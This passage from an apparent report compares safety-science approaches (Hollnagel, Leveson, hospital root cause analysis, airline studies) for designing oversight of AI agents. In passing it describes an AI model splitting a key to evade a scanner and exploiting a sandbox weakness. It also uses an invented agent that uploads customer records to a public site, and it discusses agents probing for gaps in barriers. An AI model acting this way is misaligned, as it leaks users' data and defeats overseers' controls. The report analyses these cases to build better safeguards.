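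A company that patches its oversight after each incident is like a forester who puts firebreaks where earlier fires started. This works well as long as new incidents resemble old ones. But if the company gives its agents a new tool or replaces the model, the share of incidents that start elsewhere could jump from 1% to 20% in a day. In the forest example, the first design would lose an average of 188 plots per fire at 20%, about twice as many as the second. The company could not have predicted this from its record, because its past incidents were the equivalent of fires near the road.

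The comparison depends on the owner having only ten firebreaks, so that protecting the road leaves the rest of the forest exposed. An AI company can add a new control without giving up an old one. But every check uses some of the company's limited supply of engineers' time, users' patience and reviewers' attention.

### How many rules reviewers can handle

A small model shows how quickly reviewers' attention can run out. As with the earlier models, its numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that every incident adds one rule, and that the company retires a share m of its rules each week. If there are R rules and i incidents a week, then on average

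weekly change in R = i − m × R

The number of rules stops growing when the company retires them as fast as it adds them, which happens when

R = i / m

The formula for the long-run incident rate, a / (p − r), gave 0.17 incidents a week for a company whose system changes slowly and 0.83 for one whose system changes faster. If m is 0.02, a rule lasts 50 weeks on average, and the slower company ends up with about 8 rules and the faster one with about 42. If the faster company never retires a rule, it adds about 43 a year indefinitely.

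Now suppose that each rule produces three false alarms a day, and that the company's reviewers can handle 100. The faster company's 42 rules produce 126 reviews a day, so the team leaves about a fifth of them unread. The count takes a few years to get that high:

| Time since the first rule | Rules, with 2% retired each week | Share of reviews unread | Rules, with none retired | Share of reviews unread |
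|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 27 | 0% | 43 | 22% |
| 2 years | 36 | 7% | 87 | 62% |
| 3 years | 40 | 17% | 130 | 74% |
| Long run | 42 | 21% | Keeps rising | Approaches 100% |

In the first year, the company that retires rules would see no sign of trouble. Its reviewers would start to fall behind after about 80 weeks, when the number of rules passes 33. Retiring rules at a slightly higher rate, 2.5% each week instead of 2%, would hold the count at 33 and let the team read everything.

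Growth in use is harder to deal with. If people use an AI system ten times as much, weekly incidents eventually return to their old level in the fault-removal model, but false alarms don't, because each rule checks about ten times as many harmless sessions. The same 42 rules then produce 1,260 reviews a day.

Overwork also adds to the number of rules and reviews. If it makes fixes half as likely to work, the faster company's incidents rise to 2.5 a week and the company heads towards 125 rules and 375 reviews a day, which would tire the staff even more.

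The model applies best to a company whose patches are mostly checks that raise alarms. Closing a network route adds no reviews, one good monitor can replace several narrow rules, and AI systems can do some of the reading. A high count doesn't prove that any of the rules are unnecessary, since all 42 might catch something that matters, but they overload the reviewers just as much whether or not they are useful.

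### Does Safety-II reduce injuries?

If Hollnagel is right, organisations that adopt Safety-II should eventually have better safety records. In *The Emperor has no clothes*, Cooper (2020) examined research on Safety-II and related approaches and found no published, peer-reviewed study showing that they reduce incidents or injuries. Cooper also pointed out that these approaches mostly rely on existing methods to solve actual safety problems.

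Cooper also objects to the emphasis on what goes right. About 125 million people worked in the United States in 2019, and 5,333 of them died from injuries at work. If only 99.9% had survived, 125,000 would have died. An excellent success rate can therefore still mean a catastrophic number of failures, and the same applies to an AI agent that handles millions of jobs.

Deep-sea fishing is Cooper's main example of what happens when workers decide for themselves what is safe. The master of a fishing boat makes the decisions alone and tends to keep fishing in worse and worse conditions. Where the industry has formal safety structures, the rate of fatal incidents is half as high.

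This is good evidence that rules can save lives, but it isn't a fair test of Safety-II. *Safety II professionals* (Provan, Woods and colleagues, 2020) advocates "guided adaptability", in which an organisation helps its workers judge when and how to depart from a plan. A fishing master who earns more by staying at sea is free to adapt but doesn't have that help.

The best reply to Cooper is that conventional safety management has a similar problem. Before Cooper's paper appeared, Provan and colleagues wrote that there is no compelling evidence that safety professionals improve the safety of their organisations. A survey of 5,495 of these professionals in 12 countries found that their common tasks include writing procedures, checking compliance and investigating accidents. In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (2020), Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad extend the complaint to the whole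 field, writing that "we have stopped competing empirically".

That reply makes the two sides more equal, but it isn't a reason to prefer Safety-II. Supporters of Safety-II could add that it is mainly about surprises, which are too rare to show up clearly in injury statistics. This may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, and a company would need a better reason to remove a control that seems to work.

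The evidence that rules accumulate is stronger than the evidence for removing them. Interviews and site visits in two countries found much the same kinds of clutter, but Lim and colleagues say the consequences of removing it remain untested. Water Source's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering* describes a project at Logan Water, an Australian utility, where removing clutter made work more productive. That is a benefit, but it doesn't show that injuries fell.

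### When the worker is an AI model

Nearly all this research is about people, and some of it applies to AI models better than the rest. The gap between written instructions and real work clearly applies. For example, the agent that published its results on GitHub instead of Slack had conflicting instructions and had to handle the conflict somehow.

Hollnagel's claim that success and failure share a source also fits AI agents. When OpenAI's model split a digital key into two pieces to get past a scanner, it was adjusting its work to overcome an obstacle. The same persistence helps it finish difficult jobs. A patch that made the model stop at every obstacle would prevent some incidents but make the model much less useful.

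But the usual conclusion, that organisations should support such adjustments, depends on who makes them. A nurse who departs from a procedure is normally trying to help the patient and has years of training in what might cause harm. A company has much weaker grounds for trusting an AI agent's judgement about which barriers are safe to bypass. Until it has better grounds, it has good reason to constrain the agent more tightly than a hospital constrains a nurse.

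Pointless forms make construction workers cynical, but there is no obvious reason to expect the same of a model. Long lists of rules could still cause other problems, since OpenAI's models became worse at retaining instructions during long jobs.

Brittleness is probably a greater danger with AI. An agent that meets a barrier may try other routes until it finds an open one, whereas sparks don't look for gaps between firebreaks. Copies of a model also tend to share weaknesses, so a thousand copies of an agent could all make the same mistake at once. In a hospital, one nurse may notice what another has missed.

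When an AI company wants to remove a rule, it can rerun old jobs with and without the rule and compare the results, whereas a hospital can't treat last year's patients again. The reruns wouldn't reveal everything the rule might prevent in future, but they could identify rules that no longer affect familiar jobs.

The findings about clutter and workload apply directly to the people who oversee the models, because they are human. Safety-II also makes more sense for them than for the agents, because they have to deal with incidents that no rule describes. If a reviewer notices something strange in an agent's work, the company should let them pause the job without first finding a rule the agent has broken.

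## The case that the design of the fix decides the outcome

Leveson judges a fix by what it changes. Removing a hazard is more reliable than telling people to be careful, because it still works when they are too busy to take care. In her latest account of this view, a January 2026 white paper on healthcare, Leveson rejects both Hollnagel's description of conventional safety work and his alternative to it.

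### Objections to Safety-I and Safety-II

Leveson says that no industry has ever relied mainly on Safety-I, if that means waiting for something to go wrong and then responding. Hospitals sterilise instruments before patients catch infections and write rules for giving drugs before anyone gets the wrong one. Accident investigation is useful, but it is usually a small part of safety work. Finding one cause at a time and preventing that particular event is extremely inefficient.

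AI companies also test models before release to prevent incidents, but they may still be closer to Safety-I than hospitals are. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that leading developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but described no systematic method for identifying hazards. A company without a systematic method is likely to discover many of its hazards through incidents.

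Leveson objects that Safety-II's idea of "going right" is too vague to guide a design. It covers patients enjoying their hospital meals and a chemical plant meeting its daily quota. But the plant can meet its quota and release more toxic chemicals on the same day, so more things going right doesn't necessarily mean that fewer go wrong. The example is a little uncharitable, since no supporter of Safety-II would accept the pollution for the sake of the quota. The objection still matters to anyone who has to build something, because engineers can test whether customer records ever leave a company's network but not whether as many things as possible go right.

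Leveson also doubts that people learn much from success. Hospitals used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before a design flaw and a change in how operators worked led to a massive overdose. People often don't know where the limits of safe operation are until they cross them, and each success makes them more confident.

A supporter of Safety-II could reply with the invented example of the charting agent that uploaded customer records to a public site. The agent may have often sent large files to outside sites when the local program rejected them, and nobody reported this because the files were harmless. Someone who read those successful sessions could have noticed the pattern before the agent uploaded customer records. But they would have needed to know that combining private data with an open connection is dangerous, which is the kind of knowledge Leveson's methods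 are meant to supply.

### Asking why the controls allowed it

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A controller (a person, team or program) acts on a process and gets feedback about the result. A reviewer who can pause an agent is a controller, and so is the manager who decides how many alerts that reviewer must read. The safety control structure is the whole arrangement of controllers and feedback, from the software up to management and regulators. A controller with a false picture of the process can make a dangerous decision even if nothing has broken.

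*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that chose patients for extra care by using their past healthcare costs as a measure of how ill they were. In the United States, Black patients spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the system underestimated their needs. The developers had been concerned about bias but didn't see that their choice of measure introduced it.

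Leveson describes a real case in which a hospital patient didn't get a necessary drug before surgery. The surgery was new to the hospital, the nurse had never given the drug in similar cases, and nobody had told the nurse about the change. The usual conversation between doctor and nurse didn't cover the drug, the electronic record didn't show who was responsible for it, and everyone thought someone else was giving it. A conventional investigation might name the nurse's omission as the root cause and recommend a reminder. The hospital used Leveson's approach only after the third such event, and that investigation pointed to changes in communication, responsibilities, the record system and the way the hospital introduces new procedures.

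An incident is valuable in this approach because it exposes a false assumption behind the controls. The company with the charting agent had made several:

- An agent will obey a written instruction even when it can't otherwise finish the job.
- The local charting program can handle any customer file.
- An agent that reports success has stayed within its instructions.
- Someone will soon notice if a private file appears on a public site.

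Other controls may depend on the same assumption. If the company also relies on a written instruction to keep agents out of its payroll files, the upload suggests that those files are at risk too. Correcting the assumption can therefore prevent incidents that look nothing like the first one.

Leveson's method for investigating accidents is called Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST). Investigators have used it on accidents including the Boeing 737 Max crashes and the Fukushima nuclear disaster. Carnegie Mellon University's *Applications of CAST to Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (2025) extends it to AI incidents.

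### Which fix to prefer

Safety engineers rank fixes from best to last resort, which Leveson illustrates with hospital tubing. Separate tubes deliver medicine, oxygen and nutrition, and connecting the wrong ones can seriously harm a patient. The best fix is to eliminate the hazard by giving the tubes connectors that can't fit together incorrectly. If that is impossible or too costly, the next choice is to make wrong connections less frequent, for instance through policies and training, though these probably won't end them. The last resort is to limit the harm, for instance by detecting a wrong connection in time to reverse it. Leveson says the safest solution usually combines prevention with a way to recover.

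The same order applies to the uploaded customer file, and it suggests some fixes beyond the five obvious ones:

| Fix | Place in the order | What people have to keep doing |
|---|---|---|
| Replace customers' details with invented ones before the agent gets the file | Eliminates the hazard | Check that the replacement works on new kinds of data |
| Remove the network connection | Eliminates the hazard | Check that the barrier is still closed after each change |
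| Install a charting program that accepts large files | Makes uploads less frequent, by removing the reason for them | Keep the program up to date |
| Train the model further | Makes uploads less frequent | Test each new model |
| Add a written rule | Makes uploads less frequent | Keep the list of rules short and current |
| Require human approval | Makes uploads less frequent | Read every request |
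| Monitor for uploads | Makes them less frequent if it blocks them, or limits the harm if it only raises an alert | Read the alerts and act on them |
| Prepare to take down exposed files | Limits the harm | Keep someone available to respond |

Every fix in the table needs some maintenance, but approval and alerts need constant attention, and more of it as use grows.

In the model of reviewers' workload, the company that never retired a rule left 62% of its reviews unread after two years. If its monitor flagged 98% of uploads but relied on reviewers to stop them, only about 37% would be stopped by then. A barrier that blocked 80% of uploads would still block 80%, assuming agents didn't learn to look for the gaps. But the monitor would have been the better choice while reviewers could still read everything.

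Removing hazards also leaves reviewers with less to read. If half the patches at the company that ended up with 42 rules had removed hazards instead of adding alarms, it would have had about 21 rules and 63 reviews a day, which its team could have handled.

Design changes also have drawbacks. Special connectors are more expensive and less convenient for a hospital than universal ones. A design change can also create a new hazard. Airlines lock cockpit doors to keep attackers out, but a Germanwings copilot used the lock to keep the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain. Leveson still thinks the lock is justified, because pilots need protection from attackers much more often than from each other.

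Rules that conflict with an organisation's other goals may not last. As American hospitals moved complex operations to cheaper outpatient units, they added staffing requirements, checklists and pauses before procedures. These safeguards slow work and can raise costs, and Leveson reports that doctors and nurses often waive them to keep patients moving. Managers who reward speed are part of the control structure, so a better checklist won't help much if they keep rewarding it.

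### Can engineers describe an AI system well enough?

Hollnagel (2008), in *From protection to resilience*, argues that engineers can't achieve safety through design alone unless they can describe the system. He calls a system "tractable" if people know how it works and can describe it fairly quickly, without too much detail, and before it changes. He thinks most systems of interest aren't tractable, so organisations also have to monitor everyday work and help people adapt.

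A large AI model does badly on all four. Researchers understand only part of how it produces an answer, a complete description would contain billions of numbers, and the developer may replace the model within months. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) also warns that machine learning brings enough uncertainty to require new approaches.

But engineers may not need to describe the model if they can describe what surrounds it. In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) propose shifting the focus from the alignment of each agent to the safety of the whole system. Kroll and colleagues say that AI researchers give too little attention to designing hazards out. Most researchers try to improve individual components, with better-behaved models or additional filters, although safety depends on how the components interact.

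Leveson's method for finding hazards in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then map the control structure. For each control action, they ask whether it could be dangerous to omit it, to take it when it shouldn't be taken, to take it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or too late. Then they look for what could cause each of these. An analyst studying the power to halt an agent would consider a halt that never comes, one that interrupts a critical job halfway, one that comes after the file has left, and one that ends before anyone has fixed the fault. Analysts can do all of this without knowing what happens inside the model.

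Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, add that people, like AI, are difficult to understand from the inside and can deceive. Engineers have applied STPA to organisations in which one chief executive directs thousands of people who are collectively far more capable than the executive. The comparison is limited because AI can act much faster than people and may deceive on a different scale. Barrett and colleagues say that no method is guaranteed to find every hazard, and they leave open whether theirs would work for very advanced AI. They say that if an analysis showed nobody could control a proposed system, that would be a reason not to build it.

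### A guardrail outside the model

The closest published match to the charting agent is a hypothetical calendar agent in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026). A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues, accidentally telling them about the appointment. Each tool works correctly, but using them together causes the leak.

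The researchers used STPA to turn this hazard into a precise rule that no email may contain information private to someone other than its recipient. Software outside the agent would check every action before it happens. It would block unacceptable actions, require necessary ones, allow safe ones, and ask the user about uncertain or high-stakes ones. To keep warnings rare, the software would ask only when the answer might prevent a loss.

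For this to work, every tool must label its data and state what it can do. The software could then stop a file marked "private" from going to any tool that sends data outside the company. This would prevent the charting agent's upload but still let the agent use the internet to download a better charting program.

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in a mathematical model of the system. A program that searches possible sequences of actions quickly found leaks when the rules were absent. With the rules in place, it found none among the sequences it checked, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and tell people. The result is encouraging, but it depends on correct labels, and an agent that writes its own programs can create tools that nobody has labelled. The researchers had not yet built the software for real agents, and they deliberately chose a narrow agent because it is hard to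 state precise safety requirements for one that can do almost anything.

Even a barrier that engineers could in principle describe completely can have an unknown weakness, like the one OpenAI's model found in its sandbox.

STPA can also produce many rules. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied it to an AI tool that helps engineers analyse safety, and derived 29 principles for the tool and its governance. Each principle comes from a particular hazard and is enforced at a specific place in the code. That record could help engineers recognise when a principle is no longer needed, which is difficult once everyone has forgotten why a rule exists.

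There is still little evidence that the method prevents incidents. Mylius describes a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in an existing service. Had they done the analysis earlier, it would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is impressive for the effort involved, but the estimate was made in hindsight and concerns the reliability of ordinary software. Mylius recommends a trial on a real AI system with information from its developer. Until such a trial produces results, the case for Safety-III in AI depends mostly on its logic and its record in other industries.

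The reason for aviation's low accident rate is also open to dispute. Leveson credits the design of the whole system, while the airlines' trade association emphasises accident investigation. Since aviation has both, its accident rate can't show which contributed more.

### Disputes over words and over facts

In *Debates and politics in safety science*, Haavik (2021) describes the argument over Safety-I and Safety-II as a debate with only one party. Hollnagel coined the term Safety-I, and few people outside the Safety-II community use it. Haavik doesn't discuss Safety-III, but much of the quarrel between Leveson and Hollnagel is also about labels. Hollnagel and colleagues place Leveson's theory of accidents among those that reason backwards from an accident to its causes, but Leveson says there is no such thing as a root cause. Both think a simple chain of failures is a poor explanation for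 accidents in complex systems, and in 2006 they edited a book on resilience engineering with David Woods.

They also agree that people need to adapt when something unexpected happens, and Leveson adds that the design has to make this possible. People need a way to notice the hazard, accurate information while there is still time to use it, and some means of intervening. At Fukushima, the tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement, and well-trained operators lost both their instruments and their ability to act. AI companies should check for all three conditions. In OpenAI's September 2026 case, the job kept running for hours after a person began checking it, so noticing the problem was not enough.

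A 2020 post on the blog Surfing Complexity concludes that relying on people to adapt is both dangerous and inevitable. That seems right, but people still disagree about how much engineers can settle in advance. Haavik points out that some researchers treat complexity as a property of the system, while Hollnagel thinks it depends on what people know about the system. If Hollnagel is right, that amount can differ between parts of one oversight pipeline and can change when a company adds a tool. A company could then design out the hazards it understands and keep skilled people for the rest.

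Haavik also argues that deciding what counts as the risk is partly political. Blaming traffic deaths on drunk drivers lets car makers and the alcohol industry treat the deaths as someone else's problem. Similarly, a company that blames a leaked file on its model's misbehaviour may avoid asking who gave the model the file and an open connection.

### Five questions that evidence could answer

The remaining disagreements are mostly about facts. Hospitals, railways and airlines have long experience with whether incidents recur, whether people keep following a growing list of rules, and whether anyone can remove old ones. That experience is less helpful on whether fixes can keep up with models that change every few months, or whether a lesson taught to a model carries over to new situations, so those answers have to come mainly from experience with AI.

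| Question | If repeated fixes make oversight safer | If repeated fixes make it rigid | If design decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do fixes stop the same kind of incident from recurring? | Most do | They work for simple faults but not for incidents that arise from everyday adjustments | Removing a hazard works much better than adding an instruction |
| Does a growing number of rules weaken attention? | Too little to cancel the benefits | Enough to make new rules useless or harmful | Mainly when the rules need constant attention |
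| Can organisations remove rules? | Yes, or they rarely need to | Seldom, because adding them is so much easier | Yes, if they know which hazard each rule controls |
| Do fixes keep up with a changing system? | Yes, if most fixes work and changes are slow enough | No, because rules fall behind the work | Only if people keep checking the assumptions behind them |
| Do fixes hold beyond the case that prompted them? | Often enough to reduce incidents overall | Mostly in situations similar to the original | Yes, if they correct the assumption that failed |

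## Do fixes made after an incident prevent the next one?

Hospitals have long-running evidence on whether fixes stop the same kind of incident from recurring. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, introduced root cause analysis to healthcare in 1996, according to *Team experiences of the root cause analysis process after a sentinel event*. It has required the analysis after the most serious incidents since 1997. The results have been disappointing. Studies of airlines, railways and rocket launches are more encouraging, but they mostly count accidents without examining what was done to prevent them.

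### From incident to recommendation

In a root cause analysis, a team from several professions collects records, interviews the people involved, works out what contributed to the incident, and recommends changes.

*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes the process at a 750-bed teaching hospital in New York State. Teams of six to eight people, including senior doctors and nurses from each department involved, met once or twice and settled the rest by email and phone. They finished within 30 to 60 days of the incident. Each team also decided whether the hospital had met the standard of care and, if not, whether the system or an individual was responsible.

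Researchers often grade the recommendations on a scale from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. It resembles Leveson's order of preference among fixes, but it sorts them mainly by how much they rely on people's behaviour. Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020), in *Our first review*, give a full list of hospital actions at each level. Some of them have rough equivalents for the agent that uploaded a customer file:

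| Strength | Hospital actions | Rough equivalent for the charting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | An interlock that makes the error impossible, a change to the building, a process with fewer steps | Remove the network connection |
| Medium | A checklist, a software improvement, more staff, a revised policy | Add software that blocks most uploads |
| Weak | Training, a warning label, a second person's check, a new policy | Add a written rule or require human approval |

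Hospital researchers would call human approval a weak fix because it is a kind of second check. Further training of an AI model is harder to classify as weak or strong. A developer can train a model once and copy it, whereas a hospital has to train each new nurse, but the model's training may not carry over to new situations.

### What investigators recommend

Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (*Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, 2018) graded every recommendation from 227 investigations in the public health system of Victoria, Australia. Kwok and colleagues did the same for 43 public hospitals and institutes in Hong Kong. Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (*Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, 2025) took a more recent sample from Victoria and two other Australian states.

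| Place and period | Investigations | Recommendations | Strong | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria, 2010–2015 | 227 | 1,137 | 8% | 44% | 48% |
| Hong Kong, 2016–2018 | 214 | 760 | 2% | 15% | 82% |
| Three Australian states, 2022–2023 | 300 | About 1,300 | About 6% | 51% | 43% |

The line between medium and weak recommendations is a little arbitrary, since the Hong Kong reviewers counted a revised policy as medium and a new one as weak. But strong recommendations were rare in all three studies. In the earlier Victorian study, 72% of investigations produced none. In Hong Kong, 61% of recommendations were for training or education.

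The New York hospital's investigators also relied heavily on training. In one case, after surgeons left a sponge inside a patient, the investigators concluded that the hospital's policy for counting sponges was "effective as written despite this occurrence", blamed human error, and proposed to re-emphasise the policy at two meetings. This is much like giving the charting agent a second instruction after it did not follow the first.

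The Hong Kong reports help explain why teams choose such fixes. About 30% of the root causes they listed were failures to follow a policy, which the teams treated as violations. In many of these reports, the teams wrote only that someone had forgotten a step or hadn't been aware of the situation. Once a team has decided that forgetfulness was the cause, a reminder is the obvious fix.

In another Hong Kong case, a patient got the wrong dose of the antibiotic gentamicin, partly because of unclear communication among a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist. The team recommended telling other staff about the incident but didn't explain what had been unclear, so nobody could redesign how the three communicated. Kwok and colleagues attribute weak recommendations partly to a lack of expertise. The hospitals' central authority had last run training in root cause analysis in 2009.

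### England's new approach to investigations

If weak fixes come from shallow investigations, better investigations should produce stronger fixes. England's National Health Service (NHS) has begun to test this with its Patient Safety Incident Response Framework. The NHS introduced the framework in August 2022 and made it mandatory from autumn 2023 (Couto and Welch, 2026, *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On*). The framework replaced a scheme that required an investigation of every serious incident. Hospitals now have more freedom to choose which incidents to investigate, and their investigators study how people, tasks, equipment and management interacted instead of looking for a root cause.

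Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, compared seven reports from before the change with seven from after it at one large mental health organisation. They scored each report from 0 to 2 on eight measures of quality, such as whether it avoided blame and involved the patient's family. The average score rose from 1.09 to 1.73.

The recommendations didn't become stronger to match. Under both schemes, most were administrative measures, the least effective category on the researchers' scale. Updates to procedures and policies rose from 5% of recommendations to 18%, and checks that staff had done their tasks rose from 4% to 11%. The older reports included two physical changes, one of them lockers for people's mobile phones, and the newer ones included none.

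Each report also produced more recommendations, about 19 on average compared with 8, but the organisation completed only seven of these investigations in a year, compared with 28 under the old scheme. If the seven older reports were typical, the yearly total fell from about 230 recommendations to 136. Patient Safety Learning's *Why safety recommendations don’t always work* (2025) warns that large numbers of recommendations can overwhelm the people who have to act on them. An AI company could limit its new rules in the same way, by investigating fewer incidents more thoroughly.

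Fourteen reports from one organisation aren't enough to show whether the framework works, but they suggest that a team can understand an incident well and still recommend a weak fix. One likely reason is that the team can't order a new computer system or change staffing by itself. Kwok and colleagues also mention that large improvements are difficult to carry out.

### Whether the same incidents recur

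A weak grade is a prediction that a fix won't work well. Testing this requires carrying out the fix and then counting repeat incidents, which researchers have rarely done. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, a review of 11 studies of hospital investigations, found none with comprehensive data on recurrence.

The closest evidence comes from the New York hospital, which carried out 302 investigations between 2001 and 2008. Only 106 of them proposed any solutions. Surgical teams continued to leave objects inside patients throughout those eight years, although the hospital investigated every case. Medication errors and operations on the wrong part of the body also recurred. Kellogg and colleagues blame the quality of the fixes.

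They may be right, but the repeat incidents don't prove it. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, and nobody knows how many objects its surgeons would have left behind without the investigations. A fair test would compare how often its surgeons left objects behind, per operation, with the rate at similar hospitals that made different fixes.

Hospital managers have a better opinion of their fixes. In one study in the review, they said that 84% of 277 completed actions had made things better or much better, and that none had made things worse. Managers have an interest in reporting success, so the ratings are weak evidence, but they are a reason not to assume that every reminder is useless.

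Bowditch and colleagues find little evidence that incident investigations reduce harm to patients. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* describes limited progress in reducing harm over 20 years. Progress may be limited because the fixes do very little, or because new drugs, equipment and procedures bring new hazards while hospitals remove others.

### Airlines, railways and rockets

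Researchers who study other industries usually compare accident records and ignore the recommendations. They ask whether organisations that have had more accidents go on to have fewer, after allowing for factors such as size and age.

*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) studied 310 American airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents between 1983 and 1997. It measured learning as a fall in these events per 100,000 departures. Each additional event in the previous year was associated with a rate about 0.04 lower, or 1% of the average rate of 4.07. So airlines seemed to learn from the number of events, but not very much.

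The variety of causes mattered more. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted causes into 23 types, such as pilot error and poor maintenance. An airline whose events had causes one standard deviation more varied, a typical difference between airlines, later had about 0.9 to 1.7 fewer events per 100,000 departures, or roughly 20% to 40% of the average rate. The benefit appeared mainly at airlines with few types of aircraft, and the largest airlines showed no sign of it.

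An airline executive told the researchers about two incidents at the airline within a year. A pilot took off without removing ice from the aircraft, and a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on the engines, which then lost their oil. The airline looked for a connection between the incidents instead of simply reminding pilots about ice and mechanics about covers. It found that its emphasis on leaving on time had put pressure on both groups.

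Haunschild and Sullivan also tested whether a particular type of problem became rarer after an airline had experienced it. In general, it didn't. The exception was events with a single cause, where each earlier event was associated with about 16% fewer later events of the same type. This resembles Hollnagel's view that finding and fixing a cause works for simple failures but not for complicated ones.

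Rocket launches fail much more often than flights, which makes changes in the failure rate easier to detect. Madsen and Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010) found that organisations learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, as measured by a lower chance that later launches would fail. The data covered more than 4,600 launches from 1957 to 2004, including 426 failures, according to *Making the Most of Failure*, a summary of the research in strategy+business.

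The launch study also estimated that, after a year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. At that rate, they would lose half of what they learned from a failure in about six years. The model that best fit the airline data also discounted older events, counting one from three years ago only a third as much as one from last year.

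NASA's response to two space shuttle flights shows how much the outcome affects what people investigate. In 2002, Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during launch but completed its mission, and NASA investigated very little. The same problem led to the loss of Columbia and its crew of seven in 2003. Investigators then reviewed 30,000 documents and recommended 29 changes. The press-release service Newswise reports a similar pattern in a study of 64 American airlines. The airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents but learned from near misses only when the danger was obvious.

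The third industry is freight railways. In *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, Dahlin and Baum (2007) studied the accident costs of the largest American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. Railroads learned more from their own experience when their accident rates were close to their targets, and more from other railroads when their rates were well above or below them. Dahlin and Baum interpret this as a wider search for solutions when performance is far from the target.

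### Apparent learning in random data

Some of this learning may be an artifact of the statistical method used to measure it. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) generated 1,000 random attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure. Since the chance never changed, there was no learning to find. They applied a common method, which relates the chance of failure to the running totals of past successes and failures, and the results still showed significant learning from failure.

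This happens because each run of successes ends in a failure. The total number of successes is at its highest for that run when the failure comes, so success appears to make failure more likely. The failure then adds one to the total number of failures and another run of successes follows, so the failure appears to have helped.

Bennett and Snyder studied about 111,000 liver transplants in the United States to see what happened after a patient died within a day of surgery. If the surgical centre had learned from the death, its next ten patients should have done better, but they didn't. The very next patient was slightly more likely to die, though the size of that increase is uncertain.

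The airline, railway and launch studies all used related methods. The launch study seems the most vulnerable because it used running totals of both successes and failures. The airline study is less vulnerable because it counted only the previous three years of events, which is similar to the remedy Bennett and Snyder recommend. Bennett and Snyder don't claim to have refuted any of these studies, and the studies' other adjustments may have reduced the problem.

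The transplant test was better at detecting extra care immediately after a death than the effect of a later fix. Centres performed a transplant about every nine days on average, so ten operations took about three months, and an investigation that lasted one or two months would have had little time to affect them. The test found no sign of extra care, perhaps because transplant teams are already careful, or because many of these deaths had more to do with the patient's condition.

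### The written fix or the attention

An accident leads to a written fix, but it also makes people look for other problems. If the written fix prevents more incidents than the added attention does, incidents of the same type should fall and stay low. If the attention prevents more, many types of incident should fall for a while and then gradually rise again.

The airline results partly support both views. Single-cause events recurred less often, which is what specific fixes would produce. More complicated events seemed to help only when they led to a broader search, as with the airline that found its staff were rushing. Varied experience was also associated with fewer errors by pilots, ground crews and maintenance workers, but not with fewer equipment faults.

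Changes to equipment may help more than that last result suggests, because airlines share many such improvements and a comparison between airlines can't show the effect of those. The accident rate at American Airlines fell from 24.8 per million departures in the late 1950s to 3.8 in the early 1980s, and better technology may account for much of that drop.

In *My Accident or Yours?*, Dahlin and Baum list four ways a railroad can learn from accidents. It can analyse its own, copy how others responded to theirs, adopt recommendations from outside investigators, or follow new regulations based on patterns across the industry. A hospital's root cause analysis mostly corresponds to the first of these, so its weak results are little evidence against the other three.

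Attention and written fixes probably also depend on each other. People have to be worried enough to look beyond the obvious cause, but they eventually move to other jobs, and the lesson may then be lost unless they have changed a design or a procedure. The launch research gives this some support, since strategy+business reports that the pressure to correct errors and document their causes helped organisations retain what they learned from failures.

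### Weak recommendations and falling accident rates

The two sets of evidence come from different industries, so they conflict less than they seem to. Hospitals mostly make weak recommendations and have made limited progress. Airlines have made much more progress, but these studies don't include ratings of how strong their recommendations were.

Accident rates can also fall when most recommendations are weak, if a few strong ones produce most of the benefit. Suppose, for illustration, that an investigation with at least one strong recommendation prevents 90% of repeats, and that any other investigation prevents 10%. In the earlier Victorian study, 62 of the 227 investigations had a strong recommendation. If hospitals carried out all of them, repeats would fall by about 32%, and the investigations with strong recommendations would account for about three-quarters of that reduction. Hong Kong's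 18 strong recommendations came from at most 18 investigations, so its repeats would fall by no more than 17%.

In the earlier model of fault removal, a system that gained half a fault a week settled at 0.5 incidents a week with perfect fixes. If these percentages are the chance that a fix works, the system would settle at about 1.6 incidents a week with Victoria's mix of fixes and about 3 with Hong Kong's, even if no fix added a new fault. If one fix in five did, Hong Kong's mix would add faults faster than it removed them, and incidents would keep rising.

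## Do more rules weaken compliance and attention?

The new policies and reminders that hospital investigators recommend may do little good, and although each looks harmless, adding too many could lead staff to stop following the ones that matter. Researchers have looked for this effect by counting hospital policies, comparing error rates between wards and recording how doctors respond to computer warnings. More recently, they have measured how carefully people supervise AI agents and how many instructions an AI model can follow at once.

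### Seventy-five policies for one broken hip

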